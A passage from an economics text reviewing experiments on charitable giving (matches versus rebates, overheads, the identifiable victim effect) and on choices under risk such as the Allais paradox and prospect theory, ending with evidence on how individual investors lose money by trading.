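| Version | Elasticity with rebates | Elasticity with matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, rebates capped | −0.45 | −1.17 |
| Tax, no cap | −0.85 | −0.90 |

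Without the cap, students responded almost equally to a lower price of giving under the two forms of subsidy. The charity received somewhat more under matches, so the form of the subsidy still had a small effect.

The cap also seems to have changed the choices of students who would not have reached it. Without the cap, 32 per cent of students gave at least as much under a rebate as the cap would have allowed. If the cap merely stopped generous students from giving more, about the same share should have given the maximum with it, but only 19 per cent did. Higgs and Uler then ran two experiments with 290 students, one using the language of taxation and the other the pre-tax sums. Both kept the cap, and the large gap between matches and rebates returned.

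This is harder to reconcile with utility maximisation than the original result, because removing options a person would not have chosen should not change her choice. List found the same problem when he let participants in a dictator game take money. In both studies each person saw only one version, so the results do not show which individuals were inconsistent.

In *Rebate versus Matching, Again*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kato (2023) tested whether limits on what the charity could receive, and donors' misunderstanding of the offers, explain why matches raise more than equivalent rebates. They asked 2,400 Japanese adults how much of 1,000 yen (about $7.50) they would give to a conservation charity, and carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. The charity received 271 yen more under a 1:1 match than under a 50 per cent rebate. The difference fell to 59 yen when both offers had the same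 limit on what the charity could receive. It was 26 yen, which could easily be due to chance, among people who had answered at least six of eight questions about the offers correctly, and still about 100 yen among the others.

A donor who misreads a rebate may have consistent preferences but a false belief about which outcome she is choosing. Most of the gap that Eckel and Grossman found seems to come from the cap and from confusion, and only a small part from donors who understand that the two offers are worth the same and still treat them differently.

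### When donors have to ask for the subsidy

The gap between the match and the rebate reopened when Sasaki and colleagues required people to opt in to the subsidy with one click. Among participants who understood the offers, 65 per cent opted in to the match and 64 per cent to the rebate. Compared with a group that had no subsidy, the match raised the charity's receipts by 211 yen, nearly as much as when everyone got it automatically. The rebate raised them by 113 yen, about half as much as when it was automatic.

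More altruistic participants were more likely to choose the match, but altruism did not predict who chose the rebate. Many who chose the rebate seem to have wanted the refund for themselves. The people who declined the rebate may have been those who would have given most with it, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

People who declined a subsidy but still gave money are hard to describe as maximising utility, unless the effort of a single click outweighed the benefit. With the rebate, they could have given the same amount and kept more. A donor might feel that taking a refund spoils the gift, but this would not explain why a third of people declined the match, which would have doubled their donation at no cost to them.

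Economists have tried to explain why donors respond differently to rebates and matches by assuming that donors get a warm glow from the amount they hand over. A rebate makes that amount cheaper, while a match makes only the charity's income cheaper. The model implies that donors will respond differently to the two prices, but Higgs and Uler found no difference once the cap was removed. It also implies that more people will choose the rebate than the match, which Sasaki and colleagues did not find.

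Outside these refined experiments, donations still respond more to matches than to rebates. Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, pooled 137 estimates from 26 papers and found an average elasticity of −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates. The gap was smaller outside the laboratory. They also found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the overall elasticity from −1.75 to −1.12. The amount people handed over responded about equally to both offers, as in Arlington. Donors seem to settle on a sum, and the match then adds to it. But Higgs and Uler point out that earlier experiments generally capped the rebate, and pooling them cannot remove the effect of the cap.

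Matches also outperformed rebates in studies whose samples and charities were closer to ordinary life. *When and Why Matches Are More Effective Subsidies than Rebates* (Bekkers, 2015) reports this result for a representative Dutch sample. *Subsidizing charitable contributions* (Eckel and Grossman, 2008) reports it for a charity's mailed appeal, where rebates did even worse than in the laboratory, perhaps because donors had to wait for the money. In a later mailing, described in *Comparing rebate and matching subsidies controlling for donors' awareness* (Eckel and Grossman, 2017), 73 per cent of donors accepted a match but only 38 per cent accepted a rebate. Eckel and Grossman also checked whether donors knew about the offer, because donors who never noticed a rebate could not show how much they valued it.

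How a charity asks for money can matter as much as the subsidy. Diederich, Eckel and colleagues let people donate units of a good instead of choosing an amount of money, and found that matches, rebates and discounts were equally effective overall.

### The number helped

The best-known evidence that donors neglect how much good they do comes from a survey in the early 1990s. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

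Someone who cares about each bird should pay more to save 200,000 than 2,000, though not a hundred times more, since her income is limited and each extra bird may matter less to her. Someone who wants the satisfaction of helping some birds could sensibly offer $80 in all three cases. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each was asked about only one number of birds. The survey casts doubt on the idea that people value a cause by its results, but it does not show that they lack a utility function.

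Critics of the survey said that people may have responded to the percentages in the questionnaire rather than the number of birds. Its three versions described the birds as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the population, which are all tiny proportions. The payments were also imaginary, so people had little reason to think hard about them.

Donors respond to the number of people they can help when they can compare the options. In an online game called My Goodness, 257,000 people from 203 countries made 2.7 million choices about who should receive help. On average, players chose to help strangers rather than themselves when at least three strangers would benefit, and rather than a relative when at least six would.

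The sociologist René Bekkers, who reviewed the preprint that reports these results, points out in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions* (2026) that the players chose to take part and that many had come from a website about moral dilemmas. Only 18,820 of the decisions came from the early weeks, when the researchers offered two prizes of $1,000. Helping more people cost the player nothing extra, because it only meant picking the other charity. The game shows that players prefer to help more people when all else is equal, but it provides much less evidence of how much of their own money they would pay to do so.

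### Effectiveness and overheads

Charities seldom show donors what a gift will achieve, and donors might give differently if they knew. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood (2017) tested this with letters from Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. The letters told the story of one woman or man the charity had helped, and some added scientific evidence that its programmes worked. Across all recipients, the evidence changed neither the number of gifts nor their size.

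That average combined two opposite responses among recent donors. Those who had made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small ones gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about results and small donors more about warm glow, which statistics may dampen. If so, both groups were pursuing their own aims, but only the large donors' aims were similar to the charity's.

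Many donors judge a charity by its overheads, the share of its income that it spends on administration and fundraising. This measure can mislead anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. Suppose one charity spends 5 per cent on overheads and treats a patient for every £10 left, while another spends 30 per cent and treats a patient for every £5 left. A gift of £100 would pay for nine or ten patients' treatment at the first charity and 14 at the second.

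Baron and Szymanska (2011) found that people dislike overheads, and reported four other tendencies that can lead them to give where their money does less good. Chan and Feldman repeated four of Baron and Szymanska's studies with 1,403 people online. *Understanding biases and heuristics in charity donations* (Espinosa, 2024) summarises the results and is published with the reviewers' comments.

| Tendency | Did Chan and Feldman find it? |
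|---|---|
| Preferring charities with low overheads | Yes |
| Preferring charities whose past costs were low | Yes |
| Spreading gifts over several charities | Yes |
| Favouring children in one's own country | Yes |
| Preferring voluntary gifts to taxes | In doubt, because of problems with the questions and the analysis |

They also found that people preferred charities whose overheads someone else had already paid. A donor who wants her own money to reach patients may like this arrangement, but it treats no more patients if the other donor's money would have gone to the charity anyway. Donors who focus on past costs can make a similar mistake. Someone who wants results needs to know what the next £20 will achieve, and a charity that treated its first patients cheaply may already have reached all the easy cases.

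One reviewer, Jonathan Berman, doubted that everyone had understood the question about overheads. Some participants might have thought that a charity needed $1,000 after overheads to save five lives, in which case the charity with lower overheads would save more lives per dollar and be the correct choice. The other reviewer, Amanda Geiser, noticed that people divided their gifts more evenly in a study that stated how much money remained after overheads. That study also used a different answer scale, so the reason is unclear. Still, the pattern resembles the one Sasaki and colleagues found with rebates, where a good part of the apparent bias disappeared among people who understood the offer.

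Berman also cites research by Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in which people gave overheads more weight than effectiveness when each saw only one charity, but not when they could compare charities. This change looks inconsistent, but it could also reflect missing information. A donor who reads that a charity treats patients for £10 each cannot tell whether that is cheap until she sees another charity's figure, whereas most people need no comparison to think that 30 per cent sounds like a lot to spend on administration.

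### Spreading gifts and staying close to home

Donors who split their gifts seem to do less good than they would by giving everything to the most effective charity. Geiser objected that this depends on their attitude to risk. For example, the same money might pay for either one project with a 75 per cent chance of success or five smaller projects, each with a 70 per cent chance. The single project does more good on average, but it fails completely a quarter of the time. If the five projects' chances are independent, all five would fail together only about once in 400 times.

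Suppose a donor's utility is the square root of the share of the planned good that she achieves. Her expected utility is 0.75 from the single project and about 0.83 from the five projects, where we weight the square root of each possible share, from none to five fifths, by its probability. She therefore spreads her money, and in doing so follows expected utility exactly.

Splitting donations to reduce risk makes more sense for a foundation that pays for whole projects than for Ruth. Her £20 is a tiny part of any large charity's income, so splitting it hardly changes the risk that the world's malaria patients face. If she cares about those patients and not about whether her own gift succeeded, she should give it all to whichever charity would achieve most with another £20. Warm glow more easily explains why people spread small gifts, since two gifts may feel better than one.

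Favouring children in one's own country is a preference about whom to help, not necessarily an error. It does less good only by a standard that counts all children equally, which the donor may not accept. If she says she accepts that standard and still pays more to help a child nearby, her choice is harder to defend. Even then, her choice conflicts only with what she says, and revealed preference tests use only choices.

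### The identifiable victim

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one particular person than to anonymous or numerous people in the same need. Psychologists long regarded it as one of the best-established findings about giving. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more after reading about one hungry girl in Mali than after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. If a name and a photograph changed how much people gave without changing what the gift achieved, the effect would be difficult to explain as utility maximisation.

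According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a catalogue of replications, Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended that experiment and found no support for the effect. The type of appeal explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was only 0.3 per cent.

Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 120 people about helping either one sick child or eight, and showed some of them the children's names, ages and pictures. People were most willing to contribute to a single identified child. Another team repeated the experiment with 2,003 American participants, of whom 1,835 remained after the planned exclusions. The researchers asked them to imagine they had just earned $5 and to say how much they would give towards a drug costing $500,000. Neither the number of children nor the personal details made a detectable difference, separately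 or together.

The donations in the replication were hypothetical, so the result is weaker evidence about real gifts. But it is a fair test of the original claim, because Kogut and Ritov's experiment also used hypothetical donations and the replication had about 15 times as many participants. Kogut and Ritov also reported the effect in an experiment with real money, which the replication did not repeat.

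Pooled results suggest that the effect of identifying a victim was always small. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 estimates from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and giving, so identification explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in giving. In one experiment with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the collection, allowing for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002. In the My Goodness game, the direction of the effect often reversed depending on the people and causes in the question. There is no longer good evidence that identifying a victim generally increases giving, though a particular photograph may still raise more money than a particular set of statistics.

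### An audit of research on giving

In July 2026 Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam published *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, an audit of research on giving. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes its results. The team counted 36 retracted studies between 2007 and 2022, or 0.069 per cent of the total. This low rate may mean that the research is sound or that few people check it.

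The statistics in the papers suggest that more checking would help. Of the papers that the team could check automatically, 46 per cent contained at least one statistical error, and in 13 per cent an error changed whether a result counted as significant. Seventy per cent of these errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis, when about half should have if they were innocent slips.

Fewer than 1 per cent of publications were replications, and about 60 per cent of those reached the same conclusion as the original study. Researchers do not choose at random which studies to repeat, so we cannot infer from the 60 per cent figure what share of all findings about giving is true.

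The findings that held up mostly concern requests and prices. People give more when someone asks them directly, and more when a match or tax relief lowers the price of giving, although the effect of tax relief is smaller than earlier studies had claimed. Low overheads also attract gifts, as does the chance to take an appeal past its goal. Another finding that held up is the effect of "unit asking", in which the fundraiser asks people how much they would give to help one person before asking how much they would give to help a whole group. This seems to make donors take more account of the number of people in need, which a donor with a settled ranking of the outcomes would have done without the prompt.

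Several findings about reputation and appearances did not hold up well. Pictures of watching eyes do not reliably make people more generous. Public recognition does not dependably increase giving, and Chan and Feldman found that people gave more when their gifts were anonymous. Berman doubted that this would hold outside the survey, since recognition may matter most to people who would otherwise give nothing. Thank-you gifts reduced donations from existing donors. Telling people what most others give had much weaker effects, or none, when tested again.

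In the audit, the identifiable victim effect failed to replicate, but the advantage of matches over rebates did replicate. A successful replication confirms that the same design produces the same result, but cannot show why. Researchers who repeat Eckel and Grossman's design will probably find the large gap between matches and rebates again, as Higgs and Uler did with their first group of students. It took a different design to show how much of that gap came from the cap.

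## Choices between risks in experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested expected utility using gambles with stated odds. Most of these tests concern independence, which implies that a person comparing two gambles should ignore whatever the gambles have in common.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of independence in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller sums in 1979, when 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. We can picture each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

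| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| D | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

Kahneman and Tversky found that 82 per cent of people chose B over A, and 83 per cent chose C over D. But tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Under independence, anyone who prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C.

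The same contradiction appears in the utilities. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Choosing A over B means that *u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400), so 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500). Choosing D over C means that 0.33*u*(2,500) > 0.34*u*(2,400). No utility function can satisfy both inequalities.

These answers are still consistent in the weaker sense. A person who ranks the gambles A, B, D, C has complete and transitive preferences, so a money pump would never work on them. The Allais choices are evidence against expected utility, but not against utility maximisation in general.

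The Allais paradox is less dependable than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. It usually appears when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists the probabilities directly instead of describing a gamble in stages. In some other designs, people show the opposite pattern.

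### Preferences or errors

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain sum. When they divided both probabilities by four, so that the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000. This reversal, known as the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged.

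Careless errors could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the certain 3,000, whose utility is 4 units higher than the gamble's. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the gap to 1 unit. If she often misjudges by a unit or two, she will nearly always choose the certain sum in the first question, but the chance of 3,000 only a little more than half the time in the second.

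McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by having 900 people value gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky's result implies. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuations are also biased when people make errors. They recommend a stricter test based on choices, since random errors can push a person's choices towards an even split but cannot reverse her usual preference.

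Researchers who accept that people violate expected utility still disagree about the form the violations take. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) varied the prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility could explain, including prospect theory, the most prominent.

### Prospect theory

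Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Its first difference from expected utility is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than by their final wealth. A value function then converts each gain or loss into a number. With their 1992 estimates rounded, the value of a gain *x* is *x*^0.9 and the value of a loss of the same size is −2*x*^0.9.

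The exponent of 0.9 means that each extra pound matters a little less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. The 2 represents loss aversion.

The last ingredient is probability weighting. People treat unlikely events as if they were more likely than they are, and very likely events as if they were less so. One formula, which *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses among others, is

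*w*(*p*) = *b* · *p*^*a* / [*b* · *p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*].

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.8, values chosen for illustration, the weights are as follows.

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.8% | 17.6% | 44.4% | 74.9% | 92.6% | 100% |

Suppose someone offers Tom a coin toss in which he wins £150 or loses £100. The gain has a value of 150^0.9, or 90.9, and the loss has a value of −2 × 100^0.9, or −126.2. Each has a weight of 0.444, so the toss is worth 0.444 × (90.9 − 126.2), or about −15.7. Tom refuses, although he would gain £25 on average. He would accept only if the prize were at least £216.

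Expected utility can also explain a refusal, but only if Tom has very little money. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, he should accept the toss whenever he has more than £300. Someone who refuses it despite having thousands of pounds in shares seems to care about the loss itself rather than its effect on his wealth.

Probability weighting can account for the Allais choices. Moving from A to B loses the prize on ticket 34, which cuts the chance of winning something from 100 to 99 per cent and its weight by 7.4 points. Moving from C to D loses the same prize, but the chance falls from 34 to 33 per cent and its weight by only 0.6 points. Both moves add 100 to the prize on tickets 1 to 33. With the numbers above, the extra 100 adds 14 units of value, while losing the prize on ticket 34 removes 81 units in the first pair and 7 in the second, so people choose A and D.

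Kahneman and Tversky revised the theory partly because the first version weighted each prize's probability separately. A 10 per cent chance of £100 plus a 10 per cent chance of £99 could then seem more attractive than a 20 per cent chance of £100, because the two 10 per cent chances would get a weight of 17.6 per cent each, or 35.2 per cent in total, while the 20 per cent chance would get only 25.8 per cent. The 1992 version removes this absurdity by weighting the chance of winning at least a given sum.

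### The replication in 19 countries

In the 1979 experiments, between 64 and 141 students and university staff answered each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 original questions. They adjusted the sums of money to local incomes and kept them imaginary, as in the original.

One pair of questions tests whether people judge outcomes against a reference point. In the first, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In 1979, 84 per cent took the certain sum in the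 first question, but 69 per cent gambled in the second. Ruggeri and colleagues found the same shift in all 19 countries they studied. The shift contradicts any theory that defines utility on final wealth, not just expected utility theory.

The pooled results matched the original on 94 per cent of the questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions replicated. But 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, the tendency for people who avoid risk with gains to seek it with losses.

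The share of people who preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 also changed, from 65 per cent in 1979 to 51 per cent in the replication. The common ratio effect still appeared, in that 3,000 was much more popular in the other question, where it was certain. But careless errors would also produce an even split, so this result does little to answer McGranaghan and colleagues.

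Ruggeri and colleagues calculated that prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of people's answers to the paired questions, and expected utility for 44 per cent. Prospect theory has an advantage because in a pair like Allais's it allows three of the four possible combinations of answers, while expected utility allows two. Answers chosen by coin toss would therefore fit prospect theory 75 per cent of the time and expected utility 50 per cent. This advantage is too small to explain the gap between 91 and 44 per cent.

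### How general is loss aversion?

The replication did not measure loss aversion, because none of the 17 questions combined a possible gain with a possible loss. A 2024 review by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles. On average, people gave losses 1.96 times as much weight as gains.

Critics question whether that average describes a stable trait. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that much of the evidence for loss aversion could reflect a preference for leaving things as they are. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart (2015) changed the range of gambles that people saw. People seemed loss averse when the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss. Loss aversion disappeared when the two were equal and reversed when the largest loss was bigger.

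Experience may also matter. People often demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists usually attribute to loss aversion. List found in 2003 that experienced traders did this less. Losses do seem to weigh more than gains in most experiments, but the figure of 2 is an average across particular tasks, and we can't assume it applies in every setting. This matters for finance, where economists use loss aversion to help explain why investors keep shares that have fallen and why shares have paid so much more than safe debt.

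### Gambles without risk

Prospect theory is usually taken to describe how people feel about risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the patterns it describes also appear when there is no risk. Oprea showed people 100 boxes, some holding $25 and the rest nothing, and asked what the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it added up all the boxes and paid a hundredth of the total. If 90 boxes held $25, the mirror paid $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation was a mistake.

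Under prospect theory, with the functions above, a 10 per cent chance of winning $25 is worth about $3.60, more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance is worth about $18.10, less than its average payoff of $22.50. For losses, the theory predicts that people will pay up to $3.60 to escape a 10 per cent chance of losing $25, as buyers of insurance do, but will prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $25 to a certain loss of $20.

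Oprea's participants showed all four patterns with lotteries, and the patterns were 97 per cent as strong with mirrors. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong with mirrors, although nobody could lose money by choosing sensibly. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average value with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Theories based on attitudes to risk predict that people will show the patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 per cent of people did so. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

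Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other quarter, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce answers that look like prospect theory. A person who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue 10 boxes of $25, which are worth $2.50, and undervalue 90 boxes, which are worth $22.50. He also reported that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants valued the 10 per cent chance more than the 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments.

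Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among people who made no mistakes, the mean valuation of every mirror differed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of all deviations were in that direction, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors remained strongly linked.

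The direction of the errors supports the reply less than it seems to. Someone guessing at random would overvalue the mirror with 10 boxes nine times in ten, so guessing could produce a clear majority of errors in that direction. Guessing could also produce the correlation, because people who guess will do so in both versions.

Experiments with simpler choices could settle the matter, but their results so far conflict. Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors. George Wu, another of the critics, found large differences. Random answers can't explain Wu's result, because they would make the two sets of choices more alike. Both sides are probably partly right, in that confusion exaggerates the familiar patterns but some departures from expected utility remain among people who understand the gambles.

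The dispute matters more for how to interpret the departures than for whether they occur. Tom may be choosing well by his own standards if he refuses a good gamble because losses hurt him, but if he refuses because he has misjudged its value, he would want to be corrected. In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea stressed that he had not proposed replacing prospect theory with complexity, since prospect theory had always been a description of behaviour.

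*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) instead builds complexity into preferences. In its model, the value of a gamble is its expected utility minus a complexity penalty that depends only on its probabilities. This could explain the Allais choices. The certain 2,400 has no penalty, which favours A over B, while C and D have about the same penalty, so the choice between them depends on expected utility.

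### Splitting money between two assets

Choices between two gambles reveal little about how a person would respond to a change in price. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv (2007) therefore had 93 Berkeley students each divide a budget between two assets 50 times. Each time, the computer drew one of two outcomes, and each asset paid out for a different one. The outcomes were equally likely for half of the students, and had probabilities of one third and two thirds for the rest. The assets' prices changed each time, so the researchers could test the choices against GARP, as others had done with choices about gifts.

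A student can pass GARP and still make choices about risk that no sensible theory allows. Suppose a red asset and a blue asset are equally likely to pay out, red costs £2 a unit and blue costs £1, and she buys six red and five blue for £17. Five red and six blue would have given her the same chance of the same payoffs for £16. GARP does not detect this mistake because it treats red and blue as different goods, like tea and coffee.

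In *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) developed a test for expected utility that assumes nothing about the shape of the utility function. The table shows how many students' choices fitted each description with a CCEI of at least 0.90.

| The choices fit | Equal odds (47 students) | Unequal odds (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Some well-behaved utility function | 38 | 37 |
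| One that also avoids mistakes like the red and blue one | 30 | 33 |
| Expected utility with weighted probabilities | 30 | 33 |
| Expected utility | 30 | 18 |

About four fifths of the students came close to maximising some utility function, but only about half came close to maximising expected utility. With a cut-off of 0.95, the shares fall to 66 and 32 per cent. Weighting the probabilities helped only when the odds were unequal, and in that case it nearly doubled the number of students whose choices fitted the model. Random choices that happened to pass GARP had almost no chance of fitting the weighted model, so its flexibility does not explain this improvement.

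In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with over 1,000 people each. They measured how much the prices or the odds would have to change for a person's choices to fit expected utility. Many people with a CCEI close to 1 were far from expected utility by this measure. Younger people, people with jobs and people who did better on cognitive tests came closer. The researchers' formal test, which allows for some error, rejected expected utility only moderately often.

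### Consistency and wealth

If consistency reflects skill in making decisions, consistent people should do better in life. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 portfolio choices each and compared their consistency scores with their household finances. The average score (CCEI) was 0.88. A household whose member scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, and differences in income, education and other circumstances did not account for the gap.

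The difference is substantial, but the researchers did not vary anyone's consistency, so some trait they did not measure, such as patience with dull tasks, could raise both the score and the savings. The result would mean more if people who were consistent with experimental assets were also consistent with other things.

### From the portfolio to the supermarket

Chen and colleagues found that Chinese supermarket customers' consistency in an experiment about risk was uncorrelated with their consistency in buying groceries. The researchers used the supermarket chain's records to pick 6,144 customers who had bought meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. Of these, 1,055 came to a nearby store and made 22 portfolio choices. In each, they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that one account, picked with equal odds, would count. The researchers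 paid one participant in ten according to their choices.

The average CCEI was 0.94 for the portfolios and 0.95 for the groceries. Only 1.5 per cent of random choosers would have scored above 0.90 with the portfolio budgets, and 6 per cent with the grocery budgets. The lack of correlation also held under three alternative measures of consistency.

Chen and colleagues checked each person's score against shuffled versions of their own choices, as Cherchye and colleagues had done. Although the averages were similar, the researchers could distinguish 77 per cent of people from random buyers in the portfolio task, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. People who could be distinguished in the portfolio task were no more likely than the rest to be distinguished in the supermarket.

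The gap might have arisen because people treat risk and food differently, or because an experiment differs from a shop. To find out, the researchers recruited 302 other customers for a second experiment and asked them to do the portfolio task, play a dictator game with varying prices, and divide 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. They also compared different foods and different years in the supermarket records.

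| Consistency scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Portfolios and supermarket purchases | about 0 |
| Portfolios and giving, both in the experiment | 0.41 |
| Portfolios and food, both in the experiment | 0.31 |
| Giving and food, both in the experiment | 0.25 |
| Different foods in the supermarket | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different years in the supermarket | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The food task had goods like those in the supermarket, but its format was like that of the portfolio task. Its correlation with the portfolio task suggests that the format matters more than the goods. The food, portfolio and gift tasks all used the same kind of screen, and some people seem to have applied the same rule to each. About a quarter of participants chose options near the middle whenever the prices were similar. Of those who did so with portfolios, 45 per cent also did so with gifts, compared with 20 per cent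 of the other participants.

The low correlations within the supermarket may partly reflect changing tastes. People bought relatively more vegetables in spring, for example, so it may be wrong to look for a single ranking of meat and vegetables. When the researchers assumed more about the shape of shoppers' preferences, the correlations within the supermarket rose, but the correlation with the portfolio task stayed near zero.

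Practice seems to make people more consistent within each setting. Frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket, and participants were more consistent in the second half of the portfolio task than in the first. Scores on a reasoning test did not predict the CCEI in either setting, but they did predict who avoided mistakes like the red and blue one. If consistency comes from experience with a particular kind of decision, a good score in a portfolio experiment is weak evidence of how well someone manages real shares.

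## How individual investors trade

Brokers' records show how people trade shares with their own savings. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households between 1991 and 1996. All had accounts at a large discount broker, a firm that carries out orders cheaply and gives little advice. The average household replaced three quarters of its portfolio every year. The table shows annual returns after costs, and what $10,000 would have become in six years at those rates.

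| | Annual return | $10,000 after six years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
| Average household | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| The fifth of households that traded most | 11.4% | $19,100 |

Even the most active households made money, because share prices rose steeply in those years. But they would have earned far more by buying shares across the whole market and holding them. Comparing the households with the market probably makes their performance look better than it was, because they favoured small companies, shares priced low relative to the company's accounting value, and shares that swing more than the market, all of which have usually earned investors more.

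### Costs and poor choices

An investor can fall behind the market by paying too much to trade or by buying shares that do worse than the ones she sells. Suppose selling one share and buying another costs 2 per cent of the sum involved. An investor who replaces her whole portfolio two and a half times a year then loses 5 per cent of it to costs, even if the new shares do as well as the old ones.

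In the American records, the most active households earned less than the least active mainly because of trading costs. Before costs, the two groups earned about the same. Odean had found in 1999 that, in another set of accounts, the shares people bought did worse over the following year than the shares they had sold, even before costs.

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan to find out who gained what individuals lost. Individuals as a group underperformed by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2 per cent of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and foreign institutions made nearly half of the institutional profits. Virtually all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which trade at once at the price on offer instead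 of waiting for a better one. People who place such orders are usually acting on an opinion about the stock, and in Taiwan the investors on the other side were generally better informed.

*The Value of Information* (2026) breaks down the losses of individual investors in Taiwan. Between 1995 and 1999, they lost about 2.3 per cent of the value of the whole market each year. Poor stock picking accounted for about a quarter of this (0.6 percentage points), and commissions, transaction taxes and bad timing accounted for the rest.

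Poor choices seem to matter more in some other groups. *The Value of Information* also cites a study of affluent French clients, in which those without an adviser earned 4.7 per cent a year less than is normal for the risks they took. It calls the American evidence mixed, and nobody has yet added up the losses from bad stock picking across the American market.

### Day traders

Day traders buy and sell within the same day, often many times. In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian share-index futures between 2013 and 2015. A future is a contract that sets the price of a later sale, so one side gains what the other loses, before costs.

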